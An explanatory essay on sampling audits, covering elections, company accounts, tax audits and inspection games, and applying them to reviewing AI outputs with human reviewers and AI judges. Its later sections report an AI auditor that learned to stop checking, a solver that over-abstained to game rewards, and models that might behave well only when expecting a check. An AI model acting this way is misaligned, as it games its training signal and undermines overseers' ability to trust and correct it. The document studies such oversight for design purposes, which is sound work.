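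The direction of an error also matters. If the machine gave Bob a vote that belonged to Alice, the mistake is further evidence that she won. *Doing More With Less* (Ek, Blom and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler audit that treats every mismatch as equally bad, regardless of direction. This audit can need a much larger sample, or even a full hand count where a small sample would have been enough. The paper recommends it mainly for voting rules that have no better method.

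Auditors can use a voting machine's records to choose which ballots to sample from, even when the machine itself is suspect. Suppose a county has 100,000 ballots, and the machine's records show a local contest on only 5,000 of them. If Alice won that contest 55% to 45%, sampling from all 100,000 takes about 1,200 matching ballots, because most ballots don't include the contest. Sampling from the 5,000 takes about 60. But the machine may have missed some, so officials need an independent upper limit on how many ballots include the contest, say 5,100. The auditors then draw numbers from 1 to 5,100. If they draw a number above 5,000, there is no ballot to check, so they score it as unfavourably to Alice as possible, an approach known as "phantoms to evil zombies". With this safeguard, auditors can use the machine's records as a triage score without trusting them.

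### Audits in practice

Hall and colleagues reported the first four live uses, in three Californian counties in 2008. They found the methods then available too complex for routine large-scale use, partly because commercial election software made the data hard to export. Most American audit laws at the time required officials to count a fixed percentage of precincts or machines and stop, whatever they found. Such an audit can find errors, but it doesn't limit the chance of confirming the wrong winner.

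Risk-limiting audits are now mandatory or authorised in about fifteen US states. Georgia planned one for the 2020 presidential election, but officials ended up counting every presidential ballot by hand, according to *Fight to Vote*, an article published by billmoyers.com. The margin was about a quarter of a percentage point, so ballot polling would have required a sample of more than half a million ballots.

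In Georgia's 2022 audit, people counted more than 231,000 ballot cards. Stark (2023) calculated that a standard comparison of whole batches should have required about 103,000 cards, and that his own method, ONEAudit, would have required about 1,300. Batch comparison requires more counting because people must count every ballot in each batch they draw. ONEAudit avoids this by giving each ballot in a batch a stand-in record, chosen so that the records together match the batch's reported total. For a presidential election in California, Stark calculated that ONEAudit would require about 70 ballots statewide and batch comparison 26,700, if the reported results were accurate. Stark's figures are calculations rather than results from actual audits, but they suggest that much of the counting is needed because of how counties store and report their results.

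Finding a particular ballot among millions also takes a lot of work. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) proposes a method that first runs two preliminary checks, one of them for duplicate ballot identifiers. Each check can go wrong, so each uses part of the risk limit. If each took one percentage point of a 5% limit, the final test would have to meet a 3% limit, which raises the number of matching ballots needed from the 59 above to 69.

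### When the machine is hacked

Karov and Naor (2023), in *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits*, define a risk-limiting audit as one whose risk limit holds for any reported result and any machine record, however wrong. The machine's information can make an audit shorter or longer, but the 5% limit depends only on the random draw. Auditors therefore don't have to model how the machine fails or assume that its errors are independent. Lindeman, Stark and Yates write in *BRAVO* that the guarantee holds "regardless of why the outcomes are incorrect".

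Officials commit to the voting machine's results before drawing the sample of ballots to check by hand. Otherwise, someone who hacked the machine could learn which ballots people were going to read and miscount only the others, just as the supplier who cheated Dodge's plan sent defects when it knew inspectors were only sampling. To draw the sample, officials typically roll dice at a public meeting and use the numbers to seed a random-number generator. If someone can predict or tamper with the draw, the audit's guarantee no longer holds.

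The paper must also show what voters wanted. Some voters use a touchscreen device that prints their ballot, and Stark cites experiments in which voters rarely checked the printout or noticed errors in it. If a hacked device prints "Bob" for people who chose Alice, the paper and the machine count agree, and an audit will confirm the wrong winner however many ballots people read. Officials therefore need separate checks on how voters marked the ballots and on who has handled them since. They also need an upper limit on the number of ballots, because a missing box could hold enough votes to change the result.

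Finally, the people checking the ballots must read them correctly. Suppose an election was really a tie, the machines reported 55% for Alice by misreading 5% of ballots, and the human readers notice only half of those errors. The chance of 59 apparent matches is then 0.975⁵⁹, or about 22%, more than four times the risk limit. Readers could easily miss errors this way if they see the machine's answer before they look at the ballot. It seems safer to have them write down their own reading first.

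### Audits of company accounts

Financial auditors have sampled transactions for decades, and they care more about errors in large transactions than in small ones. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, adapted the election method to this problem and added an AI system that predicts which transactions are misstated. A system trained on other companies' records may do badly on a new company's, so they wanted conclusions that would hold even if its predictions were worthless.

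Their audit estimates the fraction of a company's total reported value that is misstated. It must produce an interval no wider than a chosen ε that contains the true fraction with probability at least 1 − δ. To be completely certain, an auditor would have to review transactions from largest to smallest until those left made up less than ε of the total. An auditor who accepts a small chance of error can usually stop much earlier.

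In this example, a company has three transactions worth £100,000 in total, with £15,000 of misstatement, so the true fraction is 15%. After reviewing a transaction, the auditor divides its misstatement, as a share of the £100,000 total, by the probability of drawing it. This is called importance weighting, and it corrects for some transactions being more likely to be drawn than others. The table gives the estimate for each possible first draw, with the probability of that draw in brackets.

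| Transaction | Misstated | Equal chances | In proportion to value | Ideal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £50,000 | £5,000 | 15% (1/3) | 10% (1/2) | 15% (1/3) |
| £30,000 | £0 | 0% (1/3) | 0% (3/10) | never drawn |
| £20,000 | £10,000 | 30% (1/3) | 50% (1/5) | 15% (2/3) |

Every method gives 15% on average, but the ideal one gives 15% on every draw because it selects transactions in proportion to the money misstated in them. Using it would require already knowing those amounts, but an auditor with a good AI score can come close by drawing transactions in proportion to reported value times predicted misstatement.

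To turn the estimates into an interval, the auditor builds a confidence sequence, with one gambler for each possible value m of the misstated fraction. Each review multiplies a gambler's wealth, which starts at £1, by

1 + λ(Z − μ).

Z is the importance-weighted estimate from that review, μ is what the unreviewed transactions must still contribute if m is correct, and λ is the size and direction of the bet. The gambler chooses λ before the draw and must keep it small enough that the wealth can't become negative.

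For example, the gambler who bets against 40% might expect the true figure to be lower and set λ = −1. If the auditor samples in proportion to value and draws the £50,000 transaction, Z is 10% and the gambler's wealth rises to 1 − (0.10 − 0.40) = £1.30. The auditor has now found misstatement worth 5% of the company's total, so the other two transactions would have to contribute 35% for the total to reach 40%, and the gambler next bets against 35%. The auditor stops when the values of m not yet ruled out span no more than ε.

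Simple arithmetic narrows the interval further. After that first review, the auditor knows that at least 5% of the total is misstated. Half the total is still unreviewed, so the misstated fraction cannot exceed 55%.

### When the AI score is poor

Now suppose the AI system wrongly rates the £20,000 transaction as almost certainly correct, and the auditor gives it only a 1% chance of selection. If it is selected, dividing by 1% turns its misstatement into an estimate of 1,000%. The average over all possible draws is still exactly 15%, so the method remains valid. But a completely false £20,000 transaction would give an estimate of 2,000%, so gamblers betting that the misstatement is low can stake very little. The interval therefore narrows slowly, and the auditor has to review more transactions because of the bad score.

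If the auditor gives the transaction no chance of selection, the importance-weighted estimate averages 5% and never includes the £10,000. The conclusion therefore remains valid under a poor score only if every item that might be misstated has a positive chance of selection. In practice, this requires a minimum chance of random selection, set well above zero to keep the extra work reasonable.

Shekhar and colleagues recommend drawing by the AI score only when its accuracy is known to lie within some range, because the gamblers can then work out how much they can safely stake. When the accuracy is unknown, they draw by value and use the score afterwards as a control variate. The AI system has scored every transaction, so the auditor knows the average score to expect from a draw and can correct for draws that score above or below it. Say the expected score is 10% and the auditor draws a transaction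 with a score of 40%, which turns out to be 35% misstated. Its score is 30 points higher than expected. If earlier reviews suggest correcting for 80% of such differences, the auditor subtracts 24 points from the 35% and uses 11%.

These corrections average zero even if the score is poor, so they cannot bias the result. With the best setting, a score with a 0.9 correlation with the estimates removes 81% of their variance, and one with a 0.3 correlation removes 9%. The auditor learns the setting from earlier reviews, which shrink it towards zero if the score is useless.

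Shekhar and colleagues tested these methods in simulations that mixed large and small transactions, with ε and δ mostly at 5%. Drawing transactions in proportion to value required far fewer reviews than drawing them with equal chances. Without the accounting bounds, drawing with equal chances meant reviewing every transaction. When AI scores were within 10% of the truth, drawing by both value and score required even fewer reviews. In a set of 200 transactions, 40 of them large, control variates clearly reduced the number of reviews when scores and misstatements were closely related, and the reduction shrank as the relationship weakened. The simulations support the theory, but they do not show how well an AI system would score a real company's transactions.

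### Applying this to AI outputs

The company with 10,000 customer-service replies a day could use the financial method with little change. It would replace each transaction's value with the cost of a wrong reply, and estimate how much of the total cost at risk comes from faulty replies. But the method requires a maximum loss for each item. An auditor can use the reported value of a sale, because the company cannot lose more than that. The maximum loss from bad advice about a heater is much harder to set.

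An election also has a fixed set of ballots, whereas AI outputs keep coming. The company can close the log each night and treat that day's replies as its population, as long as the AI system cannot edit the log before the sample is drawn. If reviewers then check about 300 random replies and find no faults, they can conclude, at a 5% risk limit, that fewer than 1% of the day's replies were faulty. This result applies only to that day's replies, which customers have already received.

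If the sample is inconclusive, election officials count every ballot. This fallback is harder to reproduce for AI outputs, because the company's reviewers would need 50 days to read one day's replies. In practice, an inconclusive audit would have to lead to something else, such as withdrawing the system from some kinds of question. If the company stopped sampling and carried on, the audit would have no risk limit.

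AI outputs often lack an equivalent of the paper ballot, a record that reviewers can check them against. If an AI system copies figures from scanned invoices, reviewers can compare the figures with the invoices. But no such record shows what a good summary or a fair answer to a complaint should have contained, and two careful reviewers may disagree about it.

Karov and Naor faced a similar difficulty when they extended these audits to population censuses, because no document states how many people really live in a household. They used a second, independent survey of randomly chosen households as the reference, and tested whether the census gives each region the same number of parliamentary seats as that survey would. Similarly, a company could ask experienced staff to answer a random sample of customers' questions without seeing the AI system's replies, then compare the two sets of answers.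 This audit would test whether the AI system agrees with the staff, so it would miss any error they share, such as misreading the returns policy in the same way.

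## Tax audits: targeting, measuring and deterring

Election officials audit only to stop a wrong result from standing, but the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, audits for three purposes. It wants to recover unpaid tax, so it audits the returns most likely to be wrong. It also uses audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid nationwide, and it hopes the prospect of an audit will deter cheating. The same limited staff serve all three purposes, and the best returns to audit for one are often poor choices for another.

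### Recovering tax and estimating the tax gap

The IRS runs separate audit programmes for targeting and measuring, as Henderson, Chugg and colleagues explain in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022). Operational audits go to returns with a high risk score. The National Research Program draws about 15,000 returns a year at random, within groups based on income and tax credits, and auditors check each one almost line by line. The IRS uses the results of these random audits, but not those of operational audits, to train the risk score and to estimate the tax gap, the difference between tax owed and tax paid, which was then $441 billion.

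Random audits are unpopular because many of the people audited have done nothing wrong. Henderson and colleagues, three of whom worked at the IRS, asked whether a single programme could both recover unpaid tax and measure the tax gap.

Henderson and colleagues treated the choice of returns as a bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, where a gambler has to choose between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay more. Here each return is a machine, and the payout is the extra tax that an audit finds. Unlike a gambler, the IRS may never see the same return twice, so a model has to predict each payout from earlier audits of similar returns. The IRS also picks its returns in large batches and learns the results about a year later. Besides the usual goal of maximising the payout, Henderson and colleagues required the method to estimate, after each year's audits,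 the average underpayment on all returns, including those that nobody audited.

The study used random audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results were already known. In each simulated year, a method chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns to audit. Every method started with data from two years of random audits. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and it used 500 pieces of information from each return.

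The simplest method, called greedy, audits the 600 returns with the highest predictions. Another, ε-greedy, does the same but makes a fixed share of its picks at random. The researchers' own method, adaptive bin sampling, works like this:

1. The model predicts the underpayment on every return.
2. A formula turns the predictions into weights, keeping their order. One setting controls how far the weights favour high predictions.
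3. An algorithm groups returns with similar weights into bins, each holding at least as many returns as there are audits to assign.
4. For each audit, the method draws a bin with probability proportional to the bin's average weight, then draws a return at random from that bin.

The method can also reserve some audits for the very highest predictions. Without that option, 600 audits of 10,000 returns might work out as follows:

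| Bin | Returns | Average weight | Audits on average | Chance of an audit | Returns each audit stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8,000 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.75% | 133 |
| Middle | 1,400 | 0.3 | 180 | 13% | 8 |
| High | 600 | 0.6 | 360 | 60% | 1.7 |

As with company accounts, every return has a known chance of an audit, so importance weighting gives an unbiased estimate, but underpayments found among rarely audited returns count heavily. A $50,000 underpayment in the low bin raises the estimated total by about $6.7 million. To limit such jumps, the method can guarantee each bin a minimum share of the draws. Raising the low bin's share from 10% to 30% would give it 180 audits, each representing 44 returns.

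The table shows the main results. Bias is how far the estimates were from the truth on average, and spread is their standard deviation across runs.

| Method | Extra tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| ε-greedy, estimate from the model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| ε-greedy, estimate from its random picks | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
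| Adaptive bins, higher revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bins, lower spread | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All audits random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Targeting more than triples the tax recovered, and the revenue differences between the targeted methods are within the margin of error, so measurement costs little revenue here. But the estimates are less precise than those from purely random audits. Even with the steadier version of adaptive bin sampling, their spread is 1.7 times as large.

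The unbiased estimates are not the most accurate ones in a single run. The typical error, counting both bias and spread, is about 10% for ε-greedy with the model's estimate, 19% for greedy and 25% for the steadier version of adaptive bins. Adaptive bins have an advantage when the IRS averages over several years, because averaging shrinks errors due to chance but doesn't remove bias. Henderson and colleagues consider estimates without a guarantee of unbiasedness unacceptable for many public uses. A company that only wants a rough idea of its own error rate might reasonably prefer ε-greedy, though it would not know how biased its estimate was. The researchers could measure the bias only because they had the answer for every return.

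### Why auditing only the top scores gives a biased estimate

Suppose 5,000 roofers and 5,000 florists each underpay by $1,000 on average, but the florists in the first random audits happen to underpay by only $400 on average. A greedy method, which audits the group with the higher estimate, then audits only roofers. Its estimate for all taxpayers stays at $700 because it never audits another florist. If the first estimate for florists had instead been $1,600, the method would have audited more florists and its estimate for them would have fallen to $1,000. The estimate for all taxpayers is therefore too low on average, because the method keeps auditing a group it has overestimated until the error is corrected, but stops auditing a group it has underestimated.

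A second bias can work the other way, because a model trained mostly on bad returns may overestimate evasion on ordinary ones. Henderson and colleagues report the size of the greedy method's bias but not its direction. They found that making 10% of the picks at random cut the bias from 16.4% to 6.1%.

They also tried a method that favours returns whose predictions are uncertain, in the hope of learning more. It selected more high earners than the greedy method did but recovered no more tax, apparently because the model's predictions are less accurate at high incomes. Reviewers who always chose the AI outputs with the most uncertain scores could likewise end up checking outputs that are hard to score without catching more errors.

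### The square-root rule

A tax office looks for many underpayments of different sizes, whereas airport security is closer to a search for a single offender. In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, Press asked how far such a search should favour the most likely suspects.

Suppose exactly one of N items is bad, and item i is the bad one with probability p_i. Each check picks item i with probability q_i, whatever the inspectors have checked before. If item i is the bad one, they need 1/q_i checks on average to reach it, so the expected number of checks is

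p₁/q₁ + p₂/q₂ + … + p_N/q_N.

The sum is N under uniform sampling, where every q_i is 1/N, and also under sampling in proportion to risk, where q_i = p_i and every term is 1. Proportional sampling is therefore no better than ignoring the risk scores, because inspectors repeatedly inspect the same high-risk but innocent items.

The best choice lies in between. Moving a tiny share of the checks from item j to item i reduces item i's term in the sum by p_i/q_i² per unit moved and increases item j's by p_j/q_j². At the optimum these amounts are equal for every pair, so q_i is proportional to √p_i. Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013) prove this in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations* and give the minimum, (∑√p_i)².

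Suppose exactly one of 1,000 items is bad, and there is a 50% chance that it is among a particular ten. Each of those ten has a 5% chance of being the bad one, and each of the other 990 has about a 0.05% chance.

| How inspectors choose | Checks needed on average |
|---|---|
| Uniform, with repeats | 1,000 |
| In proportion to risk, with repeats | 1,000 |
| By the square root of risk, with repeats | 600 |
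| In random order, without repeats | 501 |
| Down the list from the highest risk, without repeats | 256 |

The square-root rule gives the ten likeliest items 9% of the checks, compared with 50% under proportional sampling. It takes 600 checks on average to find the bad item, while inspectors who ignore the risk scores but never check an item twice need 501. If they also use the scores to check the likeliest items first, they find the bad item within the first ten checks half the time, after 5.5 checks on average. The other half of the time, they need 505.5 on average.

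So keeping a record of what has been checked helps more than using the square-root rule, which is for checkpoints that keep no such record. AI outputs usually sit in a log where reviewers can tick them off, so going down the list is the better model for reviewing them.

Checking each item only once assumes that inspectors will recognise the bad one when they see it. If they might miss it, Hoogstrate and Klaassen show that the next check should go to the item with the highest value of p(1 − s)ᵐs, where p is the initial chance that the item is the bad one, s is the chance that a check recognises the bad item, and m is the number of checks already made on that item. If s is one half, inspectors should check each of the ten likeliest items seven times before checking any of the rest. This rule assumes that the checks are independent. A reviewer who has already believed a plausible wrong answer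 will probably believe it again, so a second check should at least come from someone else.

*Enhanced Security Checks at Airports* (Meng, 2012) argues, against Press, that airport staff should minimise the chance that an attacker gets past them, not the average number of checks, because they usually get only one chance to stop the attacker. In Meng's example, staff can check 220 of 880 passengers. If they check the 220 with the highest risk, the attacker escapes 15% of the time, compared with 33.75% under the square-root rule and 75% under uniform sampling. Customer-service replies are similar, because a check made after a reply has been sent can't stop it.

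All of these figures assume that the risk scores are right.

### The inspection game

In everything so far, the items stay the same whatever the inspectors do, but taxpayers may change their behavior in response to audits. Henderson and colleagues left the effect of audits on evasion out of their study. The standard model of this effect, the inspection game, can be described briefly.

A taxpayer decides whether to cheat, and the tax office decides whether to audit, without either knowing the other's choice. A taxpayer who cheats gains g if not audited and loses P if audited. An audit costs the office c and prevents a loss of L, which is larger than c, if the taxpayer has cheated.

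No fixed pair of choices lasts. If the office always audits, no one cheats and the audits are wasted money. If it therefore stops, cheating pays, and it has to start again. The only equilibrium is for each side to act at random, with a probability that leaves the other side indifferent:

- If the office audits with probability a, a cheat gains (1 − a)g − aP on average. This is zero when a = g/(g + P).
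- If taxpayers cheat with probability v, an audit gains the office vL − c on average. This is zero when v = c/L.

The penalty P appears only in the audit probability. Suppose g is $1,000, P is $3,000, c is $200 and L is $4,000. The office audits 25% of returns and 5% of taxpayers cheat. If the government triples the penalty to $9,000, the office audits only 10% of returns, and 5% of taxpayers still cheat. To reduce cheating, the government has to make audits cheaper or more valuable to the office. Halving the cost of an audit would halve the cheating rate to 2.5%.

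A higher penalty deters people at first, but audits then find less, so the office does fewer of them and cheating returns to its old level. This result depends on what the office counts as a gain. If L includes the fine, trebling the fine raises L to $10,000 and cheating falls to 2%.

### Committing to an audit rate

Some cheating persists in this game because the office can stop auditing when taxpayers comply. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study an office that announces its audit rates in advance and keeps to them.

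In one of their examples, half of the applicants for a benefit are entitled to $1 and half to $2. Anyone caught falsely claiming $2 pays a penalty of $4. If the office audits a share p of the $2 claims, a false claim is worth 2 − 4p dollars on average, compared with $1 for an honest one. Everyone entitled to $1 therefore lies when the audit rate is below 25%, and no one does once it rises above 25%. With a penalty of $8, the audit rate would only need to exceed 12.5%.

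Das and colleagues prove that a larger penalty never makes an office that commits in this way worse off, because the office can cut its audits in proportion without changing applicants' behaviour. A larger penalty replaces audits, as in the inspection game, but here the office can choose how much lying to allow. It may still allow some. When most applicants are entitled to the top payment, for instance, paying everyone at that rate can be cheaper than auditing.

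A fixed audit budget makes deterrence more fragile. With 10,000 applicants and 2,000 audits, if everyone is honest, only 5,000 people claim $2, and each faces a 40% chance of an audit, which is enough to deter lying. But if everyone claims $2, the chance falls to 20%, and lying pays. No way of assigning the 2,000 audits rules out this second outcome, and the office would need more than 2,500 to do so.

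These results come from proofs and simulations about people making claims, not from experiments on AI models. But a company can commit to a review rate more easily than a tax office can, by writing the rate into the software that sends replies to reviewers.

### A solver and an auditor

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, built a version of the inspection game with two AI models: a solver that writes an answer and an auditor that may flag it as wrong. In their equations, the share of bad answers at equilibrium is c/L when false alarms carry no penalty, and it doesn't depend on the solver's penalty. They found that training does not generally settle at this equilibrium, so they proposed changing the rewards as training goes on.

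In the experiment, both models started as copies of a 7-billion-parameter coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder. Given a programming problem, the solver wrote a program or abstained. The auditor then wrote one test meant to expose a bug, or abstained. The researchers scored each outcome by how much they valued it:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Correct program, no false alarm | 1.0 |
| Wrong program, caught | 0.5 |
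| Solver abstains | 0.1 |
| Correct program, wrongly flagged | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, missed | −1.0 |

The rewards used in training were separate from these values. For each of 80 rounds, a controller picked the rewards from eight preset schemes, favouring those that had recently led to high-value outcomes. Over those rounds, the share of held-out problems on which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. With fixed rewards, or with no auditor, that share ended near 60%.

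Most of this improvement came from abstaining on the right problems. When the researchers forced the trained solver to answer everything, it failed on 86% of the problems it would have skipped, compared with 58% of all problems. On a separate set of programming-contest problems, it submitted wrong programs 57% of the time, against 84% for a solver trained with simple fixed rewards. But because it abstained so often, it solved fewer problems and scored lower on the researchers' own scale of values. Each result comes from a single training run.

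A reward for abstaining can easily make a solver abstain too often. A solver trained without an auditor and given a tenth of a point for each abstention abstained on 97.5% of the problems.

The failure of one fixed reward scheme matters more for oversight. Partway through training, the auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as an inspection game in which the auditor had too little reason to keep checking as correct programs became common. That is probably only part of the explanation, because at the end of training the solver was still submitting wrong programs on about 60% of held-out problems. The scheme also took two points from the auditor for an invalid test, gave it one point for catching a bug, and took nothing if it abstained on a program with a bug. An auditor that often wrote invalid tests would therefore do better to abstain even if bugs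 were common.

### Random review of what the auditor passes

Agarwal and colleagues propose a safeguard that they did not test. A judge, who could be a person, reviews every answer the auditor flags, plus a random share ρ of the answers it passes. The draw happens after the auditor decides, and neither model can see it. If the judge finds a mistake that the auditor passed, both models lose points, so the auditor can no longer avoid every penalty by abstaining.

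The random share alone may not deter the solver. Suppose the random share, ρ, is 5%, and the judge rejects 80% of the wrong answers it sees and 5% of the right ones. If the auditor flags 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, the penalty must be about three times the solver's gain from a wrong answer, according to the researchers' formula. If the auditor flags nothing, the penalty must be about 27 times the gain.

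The random share also helps measure how many replies are faulty. Suppose an AI auditor flags 100 of the customer-service company's 10,000 daily replies, and reviewers check those plus a random 1% of the rest, which takes about 199 of their 200 reviews. Suppose also that 100 replies are faulty, and the auditor flagged 50 of them and passed the other 50. Each fault found in the random share counts as 100 faults in the estimate. On about six days in ten, reviewers find no faults in the random share and estimate 50 in all. On about three days in ten, they find one and estimate 150. The estimate averages 100, the true number, but a single day's estimate is unreliable. The average over 30 days is typically within about 13 of the truth.

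This estimate is unbiased only relative to the judge's verdicts. If reviewers consistently miss a certain kind of mistake, the estimate will leave it out too.

### What a penalty means for a model

A fine takes away money that a taxpayer wanted to keep, but a penalty's effect on a language model is less obvious. Agarwal and colleagues use the word "incentive" only for what happens in training. A model has an incentive towards a behaviour when "the training signal locally increases the probability of that behavior". The model does not have to want anything or reason about rewards. On this reading, the gain g is a tendency left by earlier training, such as giving a confident guess instead of admitting doubt, and the penalty P is a change to the model's weights that makes the behaviour less likely.

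Suppose the customer-service company rents a model whose weights it cannot change. Its 200 daily reviews can catch faulty replies and measure the error rate, but they cannot deter future ones, because tomorrow's model will be the same as today's. P is then zero, so the formula g/(g + P) gives an audit probability of 100%, and the company would have to check every reply.

Even during training, a penalty works only if someone applies it. Under the fixed scheme in which the auditor stopped checking, the solver lost a point for each bug caught. Under another fixed scheme, it lost nothing. The two solvers ended up submitting wrong programs at almost the same rate, 59.8% and 60.8%. This is consistent with the penalty almost never being applied, but the evidence is only suggestive because the schemes also differed in other ways.

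The definition does not cover models that reason about whether they will be checked. Such a model might respond to penalties more as a taxpayer does, but it might also behave well only when it expects a check, like the supplier who sent Dodge's inspectors clean goods.

The people behind a model can respond to incentives, as importers can when they choose a supplier. A company that could lose a contract over its model's high error rate has money at stake, and the team that decides how much testing an update needs may too.

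## Testing whether a batch of AI outputs meets a quality standard

A company that rents its AI model can refuse to release a bad batch, even though it cannot deter faulty replies. Deciding whether a batch passes takes fewer checks than estimating its error rate. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues found that acceptance sampling, the pass-or-fail testing of batches, can cut the number of checks by up to 50% with the same statistical guarantees.

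Many companies now reduce the cost further by having a second AI model grade the outputs. This AI judge is cheap but makes mistakes. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents SCALE, a method for combining an AI judge with human reviewers. It is designed to keep the stated error probabilities of the verdict on a batch at the lowest cost. SCALE extends the SPRT by letting the company also choose, reply by reply, where the next piece of evidence comes from.

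### How SCALE works

In the setting that Ham and colleagues simulated, either 10% or 20% of items have some property, and the AI judge is right about 80% of them, whether they have the property or not. Here the items are customer-service replies and the property is being faulty. The company draws a random pool of replies, whose size it fixes in advance, and works through it. At each point it can do one of four things:

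- ask the AI judge about a reply and move on
- send the reply straight to a reviewer
- ask the AI judge and then send the same reply to a reviewer
- stop and announce the result.

As in Wald's test, each piece of evidence moves a running sum, upwards if it favours 20% and downwards if it favours 10%.

| AI report | Change from the report | If a reviewer then finds a fault | If a reviewer then finds none |
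|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as faulty | +0.208 | +0.486 | −0.325 |
| Passed as clean | −0.085 | +0.778 | −0.033 |
| Not requested | none | +0.693 | −0.118 |

A flag followed by a confirmed fault adds 0.208 + 0.486, or 0.693 before rounding, the same amount as the reviewer's label alone. So once a reviewer has labelled a reply, the AI report on it adds nothing. The report is useful before then because it can make the label unnecessary or show that the label is worth a reviewer's time.

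Suppose the company allows a 1% chance of each kind of error and reserves half of that for a fallback test. It stops in favour of 20% when the sum reaches ln(1/0.005), or 5.30, and in favour of 10% when the sum reaches −5.30. If the pool runs out first, the company uses the fallback test, which has a fixed size. Before seeing any data, it chooses human labels or AI reports for this test, whichever would cost less, and decides how many replies from the start of the pool to include. Making both choices in advance keeps the first-stage results from influencing which replies the fallback test includes.

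### Where a human label is worth most

The value of a label is the average amount it would move the sum in the right direction. If 20% of all replies are faulty, half of the flagged replies are faulty, so a label on a flagged reply is worth 0.5 × 0.486 − 0.5 × 0.325, or about 0.080. A label on a passed reply is worth 0.014, and a label on a reply the judge has not seen is worth 0.044.

If the judge can also answer "can't tell", and does so equally often for faulty and clean replies, that answer doesn't change the chance of a fault, so a label on such a reply is still worth 0.044. A label on a flagged reply is worth nearly twice as much, even though the judge is least confident about the "can't tell" replies. Because faults are rare, even a fairly confident flag leaves much doubt about whether a reply is faulty. If the overall fault rate is 10%, 31% of flagged replies are faulty, and if it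 is 20%, 50% are. For "can't tell" replies, the corresponding figures are 10% and 20%, which are harder to tell apart.

When the true rate is 20%, the judge flags 32% of replies. If reviewers read only those, and the company uses the AI reports on the rest, it gets 78% of the evidence it would get if they read every reply. SCALE plans its labels this way, ranking the possible AI reports by how much a label would add after each and working down the list until another label isn't worth its cost. The ranking can depend on the true rate, so SCALE uses the ranking for whichever rate the sum currently supports.

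### The cost, and the least it could be

Ham and colleagues also derived a two-part lower bound on the cost of any valid test of this kind. First, even someone who already knew every label would need about 270 replies to tell 10% from 20% if each error probability is 1%. Second, the company must pay for enough evidence to meet those error probabilities, and the bound assumes that it uses the cheapest possible mix of AI reports and human labels.

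SCALE matches this bound "to first order", meaning that the ratio of its cost to the bound approaches one as the permitted error probabilities approach zero. At ordinary error levels, it still costs more than the bound. In the simulations, with a cost of 1 for obtaining a reply, 1 for an AI report and 10 for a human label, SCALE cost 1,093 on average, about a third more than the bound of about 825. A test that used only human reviewers cost 1,718, and one that used only the AI judge cost 2,021.

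The saving depends heavily on the price of a human label. These are the results with 1% error probabilities, from a million simulated tests at each fault rate:

| Cost of a human label | Cheaper single source | Saving with SCALE |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Reviewers | none |
| 5 | Reviewers | 20% |
| 10 | Reviewers | 36% |
| 20 | AI judge | 21% |
| 50 | AI judge | none |

SCALE sends almost everything to reviewers when labels are cheap and relies almost entirely on the AI judge when they are expensive, so it saves nothing at either extreme. At a label cost of 10, lowering the allowed error probabilities from 5% to 0.01% increased the saving slightly, from 35% to 39%.

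For the customer-service company, the replies are already in the log, so an extra one costs almost nothing to obtain. By the same formulas, it is then best to use the AI judge alone if a human label costs more than about nine AI reports, which it nearly always would. A company that follows the theory correctly could therefore test its batches with no human labels, which is safe only if it knows the judge's error rates exactly.

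### When the judge's accuracy is unknown

Those error rates can change even if nobody modifies the judge. Ham and colleagues cite a study in which apologetic or wordy phrasing substantially changed AI judges' verdicts on safety. Suppose an update makes the company's replies more apologetic, and the judge starts to flag 27% of clean replies instead of 20%. A batch with 10% faults would then get about as many flags as a batch with 20% used to, and a test based on AI reports alone would usually reject it. If reviewers also read the flagged replies, they would find that only a quarter were faulty, and the estimated fault rate would move back towards 10%. Some human labels are therefore worth collecting to guard against such changes, even where the cost formula leaves them out.

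When the judge's accuracy is unknown, Ham and colleagues add a pilot sample. The AI judge and a reviewer both grade each reply until the sample contains at least m faulty and m clean replies. The company uses the pilot to estimate the judge's error rates. To allow for errors in those estimates, it plans to collect more evidence and moves the stopping boundaries further out. The risk of an unrepresentative pilot adds at most 1/m² to each error probability.

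In theory, the pilot becomes a negligible part of the cost as the error limits tighten, but in practice the safeguards are extremely cautious. In the 10% versus 20% setting, the method uses only reviewers unless the pilot includes more than 160,000 faulty replies and as many clean ones. Since at most a fifth of replies are faulty, such a pilot would take over 800,000 human labels, to shorten a test that reviewers could do alone with about 270. The 36% and 39% savings come from simulations in which the judge's accuracy was known, so a company with a new judge shouldn't expect them.

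### Prediction-powered inference

A different approach avoids having to know the judge's error rates. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023, and Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, set out its current form. The AI judge grades every reply, reviewers label a random sample, and the company estimates the fault rate as

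human rate in the sample + λ × (AI rate in all replies − AI rate in the sample).

Suppose the AI judge flags 26% of the day's 10,000 replies. In a random sample of 200, reviewers find 9% faulty and the judge flags 28%. Because the judge flags a slightly larger share of the sample than of the full day's replies, the formula lowers the reviewers' figure. In the original version of the formula, where λ = 1, the estimate is 9 + (26 − 28), or 7%. If the judge flags too many clean replies, it does so in both the sample and the full set, so on average the excess cancels out.

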